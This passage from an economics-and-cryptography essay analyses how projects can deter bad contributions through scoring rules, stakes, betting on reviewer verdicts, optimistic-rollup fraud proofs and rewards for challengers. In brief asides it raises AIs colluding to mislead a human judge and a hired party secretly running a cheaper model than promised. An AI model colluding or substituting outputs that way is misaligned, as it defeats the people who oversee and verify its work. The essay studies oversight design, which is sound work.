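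Economists call a formula that does this a proper scoring rule. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) defines a rule as strictly proper if forecasters do better on average by reporting exactly what they believe than by reporting anything else. Paying everyone a flat $5 isn't strictly proper, because a false forecast earns as much as an honest one.

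One strictly proper rule charges $100 × (q − x)², where q is the stated chance of failure and x is 1 if the contribution fails and 0 if it passes. Suppose the project reviews everything and a submitter believes a contribution has a 30% chance of failing.

| Stated chance of failure | Charge if it fails | Charge if it passes | Average charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $81 | $1 | $25 |
| 30% | $49 | $9 | $21 |
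| 50% | $25 | $25 | $25 |

If the submitter states the chance of failure honestly, they pay $21 on average, and an error of 20 percentage points in either direction adds $4. The rule alone doesn't deter bad work, because a submitter who correctly states a 100% chance of failure pays nothing. A project would have to combine it with a deposit or a spot-check stake.

Honest forecasts would help the 20 reviews catch more bad contributions. Suppose submitters put the risk at about 8% for 75 of the 100 contributions and about 60% for the other 25. If they are right, about 21 contributions are bad, and 20 random reviews would find about four of them. The project could instead review 10% of contributions with a stated risk below 20%, and half of the rest. Those 20 reviews would find about eight.

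*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) applies a similar idea to courses where students grade each other's work. The chance that a teaching assistant checks a grade depends on what the student reported, which reduces the assistants' workload. A project with exactly 20 reviews also has to adjust its rates each week, because it can't know in advance how many submitters will state a high risk. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models both audit rates set in advance and rates that depend on the reports.

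### Why submitters would understate the risk

The scoring rule stops working if the project charges only the submitters whose work it reads. A submitter who honestly states a 30% risk has a 50% chance of review, so the average charge is half of $21, or $10.50. Stating 10% cuts the chance of review to 10% and the average charge to $2.50. If everyone states 10%, all contributions look equally safe and the project must choose at random again.

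Outside bettors have a similar reason to lie. In a decision market, people bet on the result of each option, and the organiser uses the prices to choose one, then cancels the bets on the others. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Market prices imply that the chance of a profit is two thirds for solar and two fifths for wind. The last bettor agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is one third. If the bettor corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind and the correction earns nothing. If the bettor also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the bettor expects to profit from the correction, while the company makes the worse investment.

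The remedy is to divide each charge or payment by the probability that it will apply. A submitter who states a 30% risk and gets reviewed pays twice the normal charge, because the chance of review was one half. One who states 10% and gets reviewed pays ten times the normal charge, because the chance was one in ten. The average charge returns to $21 for stating 30% and $25 for stating 10%, so honesty is again cheaper. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely marks unless those questions count for proportionately more when marked.

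This works only if every contribution has some chance of review. Forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), as long as they trust that none is zero. This requirement is a serious drawback for a company choosing an investment, which must sometimes pick the option that looks worse, but it matters less for review. A project can read the riskiest contributions every time, because reading them always reveals the answer, and needs to give those that look safest only a small chance of review. Lending is similar, because a lender must make a loan to find out whether the borrower repays. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) likewise disputes that lenders need to randomise over every option.

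Small review probabilities lead to large charges. If the project reviews 10% of such contributions, a submitter who states a 10% risk and then fails review owes $81 divided by 0.1, or $810. If the project reviewed 1% of them, the charge would be $8,100. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same difficulty for organisers of decision markets, who can face very large payouts when they happen to choose an unlikely option.

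### The gain from slipping through

Dividing by the review probability makes honesty the best choice for a submitter who cares only about the score, but submitters also want the project to accept their work. Suppose again that a bad contribution is worth $100 to its submitter if nobody reads it. A submitter who honestly states a 30% risk has a 15% chance of getting bad work through unread, worth $15 on average. Stating 10% instead raises that chance to 27%, worth $27. The submitter still profits from lying, because it brings in $12 more and adds only $4 to the average charge.

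*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who have a private interest in the decision their forecast informs. For example, a mayor asks for a weather forecast before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier subtracts from the forecaster's payment whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision, so the forecaster can't profit by steering the ceremony indoors.

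A project can't do quite the same, because it doesn't know which unread contributions are bad, but it can charge more for the bad ones it reads. The right extra charge is G(1 − r)/r, the smallest stake that meets the spot-check condition. At a 50% review rate this is $100, and at a 10% rate it is $900. A submitter then gains nothing on average from bad work at either rate, so they have no reason to seek the lower one, and the scoring rule again rewards honest forecasts. Someone who states a 10% risk and fails review would owe $810 for the forecast and $900 for the bad contribution, or $1,710 in total.

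To set this charge, the project has to know G. Small errors in G are tolerable. Boutilier shows that if the decision maker knows the forecaster's interest to within $10, lying can gain the forecaster at most $20. The forecaster is also most tempted to lie near the point where the decision would change, which is where a wrong decision does the least harm. But a large error can make the charge far too low. If a hidden flaw in a code change is worth $10,000 to an attacker, the extra charge at a 10% review rate should be $90,000, and a project that assumed G was $100 would ask for only $900.

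Few people could post $90,000. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, arrives at a stake of $376,259 for each high-risk task in one of its settings. Agents that do the work honestly get the stake back, but tying up that much money for a week costs about $362 at 5% annual interest. The prototype's stakes are much smaller and would deter cheating only when the gain is no more than about ten cents.

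If submitters can't post a large enough stake, the project has to review a larger share of contributions. With a $400 stake and a possible gain of $10,000, the spot-check condition requires reviewing 96% of them. Stakes save almost no review for code that could hide a flaw this valuable, so the project should read everything it accepts.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists using a substitute outcome as another way to score forecasts without depending on who gets reviewed. For example, a software project could score a code change by whether somebody has to undo it within six months. The project would learn this even for changes that nobody reviewed, so it wouldn't need to multiply the charges. But it would have to hold the stakes for six months, and a well-hidden flaw might not surface in that time.

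### Betting on the reviewer's verdict

Outsiders usually gain nothing when a bad contribution gets through, so their forecasts may be more honest than the submitter's. In *Of arguments and wagers*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2014), described a case in which Alice and Bob disagree about a question and both want to convince Judy, who has little time. They can bet on what Judy would conclude after hearing them out. If only one of them is willing to bet, Judy can settle the matter without hearing their arguments.

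Suppose each side thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of winning, so each will risk $100 to win $50. Judy can take both bets. The loser pays her $100, she pays the winner $50, and she keeps $50, the price of one review in the running example. If they are less sure and will only risk $3 for every $2 they could win, each has to stake $150 for Judy to make the same $50. So Judy hears cases where people disagree strongly enough to pay for her time. She earns the same whatever she decides, unlike a reviewer who keeps the deposits on rejected work.

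Alice and Bob can use the same method for smaller claims within their argument, such as whether a study is reliable. Judy may then need to examine only a few claims in an argument too long for her to follow as a whole. Christiano also suggests replacing money with points that stand for minutes of Judy's attention, so people don't need to be rich to take part. If the argument contains 100 similar claims, no bet should exceed about a tenth of all the points, or luck would matter too much.

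A commenter objected that the odds would depend on whether Alice or Bob was richer and more willing to gamble. Christiano replied that the scheme works as long as one of them is willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. The commenter also worried that Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy, especially if they were AIs. Christiano agreed that the scheme relies on some experts wanting to argue for the truth. An AI-written contribution might not attract such an expert, because most people have no reason to study a stranger's minor code change.

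Buterin's proposal faces this difficulty on a larger scale. Anyone can bet at even odds on whether the moderator would approve or reject a post, and the site hides posts that have more money against them than for them. The moderator might read fewer than one post in 10,000, and the site refunds bets on the rest. Buterin suggests that a forum could require authors to bet perhaps $0.50 on their own posts. If the moderator picks posts at random, a spammer loses at most 0.005 cents per post on average. The scheme therefore relies on other people to bet against spam quickly enough to hide it.

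People who bet against a post earn something only if somebody has bet the other way. Buterin expected spammers to supply the money by betting on their own posts to keep them visible. A developer who tried the design on a Reddit forum thought that most bets against spam would go unopposed, and people would still have to pay a transaction fee to place them. Buterin also warned that a moderator who alone decides the verdicts could secretly bet on them, and recommended having a group vote in public instead. The same risk applies to a project's reviewers, so they should not be allowed to bet.

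A computer model can make forecasts where people have no reason to bet. In *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, Christiano (2016) proposed training a model on a trusted moderator's verdicts, with readers' judgments as further evidence. The moderator would judge a few comments, and the model would predict the moderator's verdict on the rest.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

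Markets that forecast replications are the closest test of these ideas. Replicating a finding means repeating the published experiment to see whether it gives the same result, which takes far longer than judging whether the result looks plausible. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 findings would replicate, and found both markets and surveys informative. According to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, the pooled markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%.

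In those projects, the organisers had already decided what to replicate. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) instead used market prices to choose most of the experiments. The organisers gave researchers $50 each to bet on 41 social science experiments, and 162 researchers traded over two weeks. The organisers then replicated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. A winning share in either of the random two paid 8.5 times the normal amount (17/2), which is the same correction as dividing by the review probability of 2/17.

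Ten of the 12 experiments with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. The market's average squared error was 0.188, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. A simple survey of the same people did almost as well, at 0.202. These figures are uncertain because there were only 26 replications, and selecting experiments with the highest and lowest prices should have made the market look more accurate than it would on experiments with middling prices. Still, a reviewer who read only the 12 lowest-priced experiments would have found eight failures, compared with an average of between five and six in a random 12 of the 26.

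Such a market would be too expensive for ordinary code changes. The traders' starting money came to about $8,100, or nearly $200 per experiment. That is reasonable next to the cost of a replication with a thousand participants, but it is nearly four times the cost of a $50 review. A project would need much cheaper forecasts, from a quick survey, an AI model or the submitters themselves.

Holzmeister and colleagues also discuss which prices should trigger a replication. Replicating the findings with the lowest prices catches the most false ones, while replicating those priced near 50% resolves the most uncertainty. A project that accepts unread work usually benefits more from catching bad contributions, and it should also consider how much harm each could do. A 10% chance of a flaw that would do $5,000 of damage justifies a $50 review better than a 60% chance of one that would do $100.

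The project in the running example also has to keep some of its 20 reviews for random checks. Suppose it picks 18 contributions by their forecasts and two at random from the other 82. A bad contribution that looks safe then has a 2.4% chance of review, and a stake of $4,000 is needed to deter someone who would gain $100 from it. If the project picks 15 by forecast and five at random, the required stake falls to $1,600, and with ten of each it falls to $800. Better forecasts make it more useful to choose reviews by forecast, but each review moved away from random checks raises the stake that honest submitters must put up.

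## Accepting by default and reviewing only when challenged

A project can also accept every contribution by default, hold the submitter's bond for a fixed period, and review only the contributions that an outside challenger stakes money against. If challengers dispute five of the 100 weekly contributions in the running example, review costs $250 instead of $5,000. Optimistic rollups handle financial records this way. The three leading ones, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025).

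### How an optimistic rollup works

A blockchain is a shared record maintained by many computers, with no single owner. On Ethereum, every computer repeats every calculation, such as working out everybody's balance after a batch of payments. This means nobody has to trust anyone else's arithmetic, but it makes calculation very expensive. Rollups therefore do their calculations elsewhere and use Ethereum mainly to store the list of transactions and settle disputes.

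On Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main rollup, an operator posts a bond and, about once an hour, a claim stating the result of the latest transactions. Ethereum does not check the claim. If nobody who redoes the calculation objects within about a week, a program on Ethereum confirms the claim and the operator can withdraw the bond. If somebody posts a conflicting claim and a bond, the program resolves the dispute and the loser forfeits their bond. *Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) describes the original design, in which the winner received half of the loser's bond and the blockchain kept the other half as payment for resolving the dispute.

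### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The rollup is meant to avoid the expense of running the whole calculation on Ethereum, so to settle a dispute, the two parties search for the first step on which they disagree, and Ethereum checks only that step. This procedure is called an interactive fraud proof.

Suppose the calculation starts at 1 and doubles the number eight times. The correct result is 256, but the operator claims 264. The parties compare their values at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on.

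| Round | Compare after step | Operator's value | Challenger's value | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 | Steps 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 66 | 64 | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 | 32 | Step 6 |

Both parties accept that the value was 32 after step 5. Ethereum doubles 32, gets 64, and the operator loses.

Each round halves the disputed part, so 40 rounds are enough for 2<sup>40</sup> steps, or about 1.1 trillion. The parties can also cut the disputed part into more pieces each round. With ten pieces, a trillion steps take 12 rounds.

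In a real dispute, each "value" is the entire memory of a computer, which is too large to post, so the parties post a short hash of it instead. Any change to the memory produces a different hash. At the last step, one party reveals the small part of the memory that the step uses, and Ethereum executes a single instruction.

### One honest challenger is enough

An honest party can always win such a dispute, because an opponent who defends a false result must eventually defend a false step. One honest challenger can therefore defeat any number of dishonest ones, whereas a vote would need an honest majority.

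This guarantee has several conditions. Someone has to redo the calculations and be ready to object, as *Looking for Attention* (2025) stresses, and it isn't obvious why anyone would bother when operators are nearly always honest. That person needs the same transactions and starting point as the operator, and the calculation must be deterministic, meaning it gives the same result on every correct computer. Their messages have to reach Ethereum before the deadline, and they need enough money to finish the dispute. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, therefore define "one honest player" by the resources available for the defence rather than by the number of people.

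The refereeing program must also be free of serious errors. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* disclosed a flaw in a backup version of its program, which an audit had caught before any funds were at risk. An attacker would have needed about 300 ether in bonds to play a dispute through to the last step. Optimism's managers could also have cancelled the dispute by hand, so people remained as a backup even though the system was designed to run on proofs alone.

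### Why the window lasts a week

A challenger needs only hours to redo the calculation and make the necessary moves. The rest of the week protects against censorship, because an attacker with enough influence over which messages enter the blockchain could keep a challenger's objection out for a while. Arbitrum explains the seven days as the longest an attacker could plausibly block objections before Ethereum's community stepped in. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), which describes the dispute protocol that Arbitrum One adopted in February 2025, therefore sets the window to the longest expected censorship plus the few hours needed for the moves. The live setting is 6.4 days, according to Arbitrum's *BoLD* guide.

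The original Arbitrum protocol gave each party about a week in total for all its moves, with a clock that ran only during that party's turn, as in chess. A dispute between two parties therefore ended within about two weeks, even if one of them stalled throughout and censorship delayed the other. With a separate week for each move, a dispute with 40 moves could have lasted most of a year.

### How large the bonds are

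An operator on Arbitrum One has to post a bond of 3,600 ether. Arbitrum based the amount on the harm from delay. Somebody who posts a false claim just before the window closes will lose the dispute, but can hold up every pending withdrawal from the rollup for another week. In October 2024 the rollup held about $3.4 billion for its users. At 5% annual interest, delaying all of that money for a week would cost them about $3.27 million. At the price Arbitrum used, the bond was worth about $9.2 million, nearly three times as much.

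The bond is far too small to deter theft by itself. By the spot-check condition, a $9.2 million bond deters somebody who could steal $3.4 billion only if the chance of a challenge is at least 99.7%. The money is safe because detection is almost certain, and the bond mostly discourages nuisance. A software project could not copy these proportions. If challengers notice only half of all bad contributions, the bond must be as large as the gain from getting one through.

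### Attacks that delay or exhaust

Kalodner and colleagues worried that a challenger might deliberately lose to help a false claim through. In their design, a challenge therefore cancels the claim even if the operator wins, and the operator has to post it again. But this lets anyone willing to keep losing deposits stall the system indefinitely, so they relied on large deposits to make stalling too expensive.

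Arbitrum's first live protocol had a different weakness because it limited each party to one dispute at a time. An attacker with ten accounts could post a false claim from one and stake the other nine on the correct claim. The first account would dispute with each of the nine in turn, and the nine would each lose on purpose as slowly as the time limits allowed. By Alvarez and colleagues' formula, this delays the result by roughly 20 challenge periods, or about 20 weeks, and costs the attacker ten stakes. Arbitrum therefore restricted disputes to a list of well-known parties.

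BoLD prevents this trick by requiring each claim to include a hash that covers every intermediate result. An account that backs the correct claim can no longer give a wrong midpoint, because the referee would reject it. Nobody can lose on behalf of the correct claim, so anyone can defend it without trusting its other defenders. All disputes can then run at once and finish within two challenge periods, no matter how many false claims the attacker posts.

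But the defenders have to answer all of those claims, and an attacker may hope that they run out of money before they get their refunds. Victor Shoup, a co-author of BoLD, gives a formula for a simplified version in *Fraud Proof Protocols*. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the bond on each claim and P the cost of refuting one. The attacker can afford T/B false claims, so the defenders need

(T/B)P + B.

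A larger bond means an attacker can make fewer false claims, but the defenders have to post it too. If the attacker has T to spend and each refutation costs P, the defenders need the least money when the bond is √(TP), and they then need 2√(TP) in total. Against an attacker with 3 million ether, and with each refutation costing 1.3 ether, the best bond is about 2,000 ether and the defenders need about 4,000.

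The version on Arbitrum One needs less computation but is harder to defend. It resolves a dispute in three stages, which identify the disputed block of transactions, then a range of instructions within it, and finally a single instruction. The later stages require further bonds of 555 and 79 ether. Arbitrum chose these amounts so that attackers must spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would have required an opening bond of a million ether, then worth $2.56 billion.

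Tournaments reduce the defenders' costs. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) pairs rival claims in a knockout competition, so false claims eliminate one another and defenders of the honest claim play only one match per round. Eliminating a thousand false claims takes about ten rounds. Tournaments can be slow, however, because each round must include extra time in case of censorship. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims could make even a simple tournament last five weeks, compared with two weeks under BoLD.

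Dave, the newer tournament by Nehab and colleagues, spreads one time allowance over the whole competition. Each round gives a claim's defenders eight hours of grace. A claim that runs out of time gets a mark and is eliminated only after 21 marks. The limit is 21 because 21 periods of eight hours make a week, the longest censorship assumed in the design. Nehab and colleagues work for Cartesi, a rival of Arbitrum, and compared the designs under an attack costing 3 million ether.

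| Protocol | Defenders' bond (ether) | Defenders' expenses (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoLD, three stages | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |
| BoLD, one stage | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| Earlier tournament, one stage | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |

Shoup objects that Dave's three-ether bond makes small delays too cheap. A single false claim can hold up withdrawals for about 42 hours without any censorship. With average withdrawals, users would lose about 1.4 ether in interest, which the bond covers. But they would lose about 24 ether if the attacker timed the claim to catch one of the occasional withdrawals of 100,000 ether, and about 200 if everybody were trying to leave at once. Dave protects defenders with little money, while BoLD protects users who are waiting, so neither design is simply better.

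These designs help less when the referee is human. Defenders of a rollup can buy more computing power during an attack, and they get the money back if they win. A project that can do 20 reviews a week can't quickly buy more hours from the few people who know its code, so 200 frivolous challenges would occupy its reviewers for ten weeks even if forfeited stakes paid for every review.

Rollups may soon no longer need interactive disputes. Shoup suggests that an operator who faces a challenge could produce a zero-knowledge proof, the kind of quickly checkable proof that Joseph proposed for bug bounties. Proving every hourly claim could cost up to $14 million a year by Shoup's estimate, while proving only the disputed ones would cost almost nothing when challenges are rare. Base already has challengers submit either a zero-knowledge proof or a proof from secure hardware. These systems still check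 only what somebody disputes, but without the long exchange of midpoints.

### Few disputes in practice

Real disputes on the main rollups seem to be very rare. One commenter on Shoup's note wrote of the bisection game that "it's really not happening". Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays a recorded dispute, but from a test network, where no real money was at risk.

The lack of major disputes could mean that the bonds and the near-certainty of detection deter fraud, as the designers intended. But it began before some of these defences existed. Blockworks' *Optimism’s permissionless fault-proof system is now on OP Sepolia* describes a period when Optimism had a seven-day challenge window but no working system for proving fraud. It relied on a small group of trusted people who could upgrade the software if they noticed something wrong. Optimism later introduced fault proofs on its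 main network, but its Security Council can still restrict disputes to approved participants if the system fails, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization*. Years without a major dispute are therefore weak evidence that open challenges would work against a determined attacker.

### Checking that a model produced an output

The same method can check whether somebody ran an AI model correctly. A stranger paid to run a large model might run a smaller, cheaper one instead. In opML, short for optimistic machine learning, the stranger posts the output and anyone can dispute it, typically for seven days. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) notes that this costs little more than running the model normally. However, a dispute requires the parties to reproduce the model's intermediate calculations, which could expose a user's private prompt. A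 challenger also needs a copy of the model, so outsiders can't check the output of a company that keeps its model secret.

Honest parties can also get different results from the same computation, because computers round numbers as they go and the order of additions can change the answer. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition depends on the chip and the software. Even a slight difference in the numbers produces completely different hashes, so the dispute procedure would penalise one of the honest parties.

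*Verde* (2025) fixes the order of operations so that different kinds of hardware give identical results down to the last digit, both when training a model and when running it. A system could instead calculate with extra digits and then round, but *Verde* notes that errors sometimes spread beyond the extra digits. It could also use whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places, although this changes the model's calculations. Random word choices are easier to handle because the parties can agree on the source of randomness in advance (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

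*TAO* (2025) allows small differences between results. It measures how much each type of operation normally varies between chips and uses this to set a tolerance, so a dispute follows only the differences that exceed it. Once the parties have narrowed the disagreement to one operation, the referee checks whether the difference exceeds the theoretical limit on rounding error. If that limit is too loose to decide, a committee votes. This lets people use their hardware normally, but it is less certain than a fraud proof because the result may depend on an honest committee. *TAO* weakens the claim in *Game of Coding* (2026) that optimistic verification is ineffective for approximate calculations. The claim holds for systems that require identical outputs, but not for all optimistic systems.

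### What winning a dispute proves

All of these systems establish that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, but not that the output is any good. If a model invents a bug in curl, and the submitter posts a bond on the claim that the model wrote the report, the submitter will win any dispute. The reviewers would still have to find out whether the bug exists.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* contrasts this with Proof of Quality, in which other models score the output. Scoring the output addresses what reviewers care about, but people can search for nonsense that scores well. A fraud proof would not help, because the score can be misleading even when every step of the scoring is correct.

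Programs can settle some claims within a contribution, such as whether a certain input makes curl crash. A project rarely needs bisection for this, because a maintainer can usually run the whole demonstration on a laptop. Ethereum needs bisection because computation there is so expensive. A human has to judge whether the crash is a serious vulnerability.

The part of a rollup that projects can use is therefore the acceptance rule, with its bond and waiting period.

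### Which contributions can wait

Users of a rollup can spend money within it straight away. Only withdrawals to Ethereum have to wait a week, because Ethereum can't reverse a withdrawal once the money has left. A project could similarly let a contribution take effect immediately wherever the project can undo the consequences, and delay only the step it can't undo.

| Contribution | Can happen during the window | Should wait until it closes |
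|---|---|---|
| Code change | Adding it to the development version | Releasing it to users |
| Bug report | Starting work on a fix | Paying the reward |
| Paper | Posting it as unreviewed | Changing how doctors treat patients |
| Factual claim | Showing it with a warning | Acting on it in a way that is hard to reverse |

Even the middle column has risks. A malicious code change could steal passwords as soon as the project's automatic tests run it, so the project has to isolate those tests or review the change first. The same applies to an AI agent that asks to delete data, send money or publish a secret. If a challenger wins a week after a secret is published, they can take the agent's bond, but the secret is already public.

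Contributions that others build on become harder to undo as the challenge window runs. On Arbitrum, one dispute delays all pending withdrawals. In a software project, removing a week-old change may mean reworking every later change that depends on it. Default acceptance therefore suits self-contained work, such as a translation or an optional feature, better than changes to code that the whole program uses.

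Some good contributions can't wait either. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, holding back the repair for a week leaves users exposed. The project has to review such a repair immediately, and it needs a way to stop submitters from marking everything as urgent.

The right window length also differs, because a rollup's challenger can find any error within hours, while a hidden flaw in code may go unnoticed for years. If a flaw has an even chance of being found within 30 days, and the daily chance of finding it stays constant, a one-week window catches only about 15% of such flaws. Catching 90% takes about 100 days. Waiting that long costs an honest submitter with a $1,900 bond about $26 in interest at 5% a year, which is affordable, but few projects could delay every release by three months.

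## Giving challengers a reason to check

Accepting contributions by default works only if somebody looks for the bad ones. Checking costs money, and a challenger who checks a good contribution earns nothing. When bad contributions are rare, challengers lose money and stop checking. Submitters can then send bad work safely, so it becomes common again. This problem, called the verifier's dilemma, first got attention among cryptocurrency miners, who are supposed to check each other's work for free while racing to finish their own. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame it for an incident in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole Bitcoin network.

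### The inspection game

Suppose a check costs a challenger $50 (k) and a successful challenge earns $1,000 (B). A bad contribution is worth $100 (G) to its submitter if nobody checks it, and costs the submitter a $1,900 stake (S) if somebody does. For now, assume that checks are always right and that challengers post no stake.

| | A challenger checks | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bad contribution | Submitter loses $1,900, challenger gains $950 | Submitter gains $100 |
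| Good contribution | Challenger loses $50 | No gain or loss |

Economists call this an inspection game, which they also use to study police and criminals. Neither side can settle on one choice, because if challengers always checked, nobody would send bad work and checking would waste money, while never checking would let everybody send bad work. The game has a balance point where each side is indifferent between its two options.

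If a share b of contributions is bad, a check earns the challenger bB − k on average. This is zero when

b = k/B = $50/$1,000 = 5%.

For the submitter, the earlier spot-check condition applies, with challengers doing the checking. Bad work breaks even when the share checked is

r = G/(G + S) = $100/$2,000 = 5%.

Of 100 weekly contributions, five are then bad, and challengers check five of the 100. Over four weeks, they catch one of the 20 bad contributions, which earns them just enough to pay for their checks. The project accepts the other 19 bad contributions.

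Spot checks by the project itself would work much better than challengers who check for rewards, while covering almost the same share of contributions. If a project announces that it will read 6% of contributions, and keeps doing so even when it finds nothing, every deliberately bad contribution becomes unprofitable. Challengers can't make that promise, because they would lose money if they kept checking and found nothing.

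### Why a larger stake can reduce checking

The share of bad contributions, k/B, does not depend on the submitter's stake. If the project raises the stake from $1,900 to $9,900 and leaves the reward at $1,000, submitters at first send less bad work. Challengers then find less and check less, until bad work is as common as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). He concluded that heavier penalties lead to less policing and the same amount of crime, and that governments should change police incentives instead.

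A project can do that by paying challengers a share of the stake, so that a larger stake also means a larger reward.

| Submitter's stake | Challenger's reward | Share checked | Share bad | Bad ones accepted per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,900 | $1,000 | 5% | 5% | 475 |
| $9,900 | $1,000 | 1% | 5% | 495 |
| $1,900 | $950 (half the stake) | 5% | 5.3% | 500 |
| $9,900 | $4,950 (half the stake) | 1% | 1% | 100 |

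The larger stake lets slightly more bad contributions through when the challenger's reward is fixed, but cuts the number by four fifths when the reward is half the stake, even though challengers check less often.

People don't follow the theory exactly. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of the game for money. Half could steal from each other, and half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained five points, and the fine was either six or 25. In theory, the higher fine should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Instead, both fell, thefts more strongly than inspections. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime*, Rauhut (2015) ran an experiment with 200 people. Larger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as predicted, but also increased inspection, which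 the theory did not predict.

A larger stake would therefore probably deter some bad work even with a fixed reward. But these players were strangers who met for 30 rounds. Someone who runs thousands of submissions through an AI agent can measure how often challengers check, and is likely to behave more as the theory predicts.

### Why more money and more challengers are not enough

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, show that no reward paid only for catching false claims can keep everyone checking all the time. A higher reward makes checking more attractive, but it also makes false claims rarer, and checkers earn nothing when there are no false claims to catch.

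Adding challengers doesn't help either. In their model, challengers who catch the same false claim split the reward, so each checks less often when there are more of them. The chance that at least one checks stays the same, but false claims become more common, because challengers who expect a smaller reward per catch need more false claims to cover the cost of checking. In an example with a billion dollars at risk, a single challenger checks 99.9% of claims, and about 0.9 in a million are false. With twelve challengers, each checks about 44%, and 5.3 in a million are false. The effect is tiny in the running example, because challengers check so few contributions that they rarely pick the same one. Even a very large number of challengers would raise the share of bad contributions only from 5% to 5.1%.

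The example also shows why rollups can tolerate the dilemma. A check costs about $1, and a challenger who catches a false claim wins the operator's $1 million deposit. With one challenger, a false claim would get through about once in a billion claims, or less than once in 100,000 years at one claim an hour. A project that offers $1,000 for a $50 check has much weaker protection.

Some challengers have reasons to check besides the reward. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, points out that frequent users of a rollup may check it to protect their own transactions. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, fining challengers L for missing a false claim lowers the bad share from k/B to k/(B + L). A challenger's own loss of L from a bad contribution has the same effect. A company that would lose $4,000 from a bad change to software it relies on will therefore keep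 checking until only 1% of contributions are bad.

### Paying for proof of attention

To keep challengers checking all the time, somebody has to pay them even when they find nothing. The payer then needs to know that they checked. For computations, an attention test solves this problem.

In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, each checker combines the result of the computation with a secret number and hashes the two together. If the hash falls below a set threshold, the checker has to post a reply. Nobody can tell whether a reply is due without knowing the result, so checkers have to do the computation every time. If a reply is due with probability P, earns a payment m and costs a negligible amount to post, and a checker who misses one loses a stake L, then checking pays when

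P(m + L) > k.

If a check costs $1 and a checker has to reply 1% of the time, the payment and the stake together must exceed $100. *Looking for Attention* proposes a simpler test, in which the rollup occasionally picks one checker at random, who must supply two hashes that combine to give the one the operator posted. In its model, testing in under 1% of periods, with penalties below $1,000, is enough to make checking worthwhile.

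Checkers can cheat by sharing answers. In *Proof of Diligence*, Sheng, Rana and colleagues had ten paid operators watch two rollups on a test network. Their analysis found that such operators would do best by colluding, so they added a secret reward for any member who exposes the group. In *One Node, Two Roles*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) object that the reward does not stop a single operator from registering under many names, doing the computation once and collecting many payments.

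Anchuri and colleagues calculate how many independent operators a reward can support. Let c be the cost of doing the computation and d the cost of claiming under one more name. If the total reward does not shrink as names are added, a balance with one name per operator can hold at most

1 + 2d/c

operators. If the computation costs $1 and another name costs 50 cents, the limit is two. An existing operator gains more by adding names than a newcomer gains by starting from scratch. For Arbitrum One, they find a limit of two under the default settings, and of 29 if each name has to produce a proof covering 16 times as much data.

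Attention tests don't carry over to human review, because reading a code change carefully doesn't produce a hash that proves the reviewer did it. A reviewer can write "looks fine" without reading the change. The nearest equivalent is to hide an error in a change and see which reviewers report it.

### Planting errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a system that pays strangers to run computations for Ethereum programs. They reasoned that paying people to check gives them no reason to check properly, and that paying them to find errors works only if they expect errors to exist. Truebit therefore introduces errors deliberately. The person who runs a computation prepares a correct and an incorrect answer, and about once in 1,000 tasks a random draw forces them to submit the incorrect one. Whoever reports it wins a jackpot.

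The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that find nothing. If one task in 1,000 has a planted error and each check costs $50, the jackpot must be at least $50,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner limit each jackpot to a third of the fund, so the fund would need at least $150,000. They estimated that users would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the task's cost, partly because people dislike being paid so irregularly.

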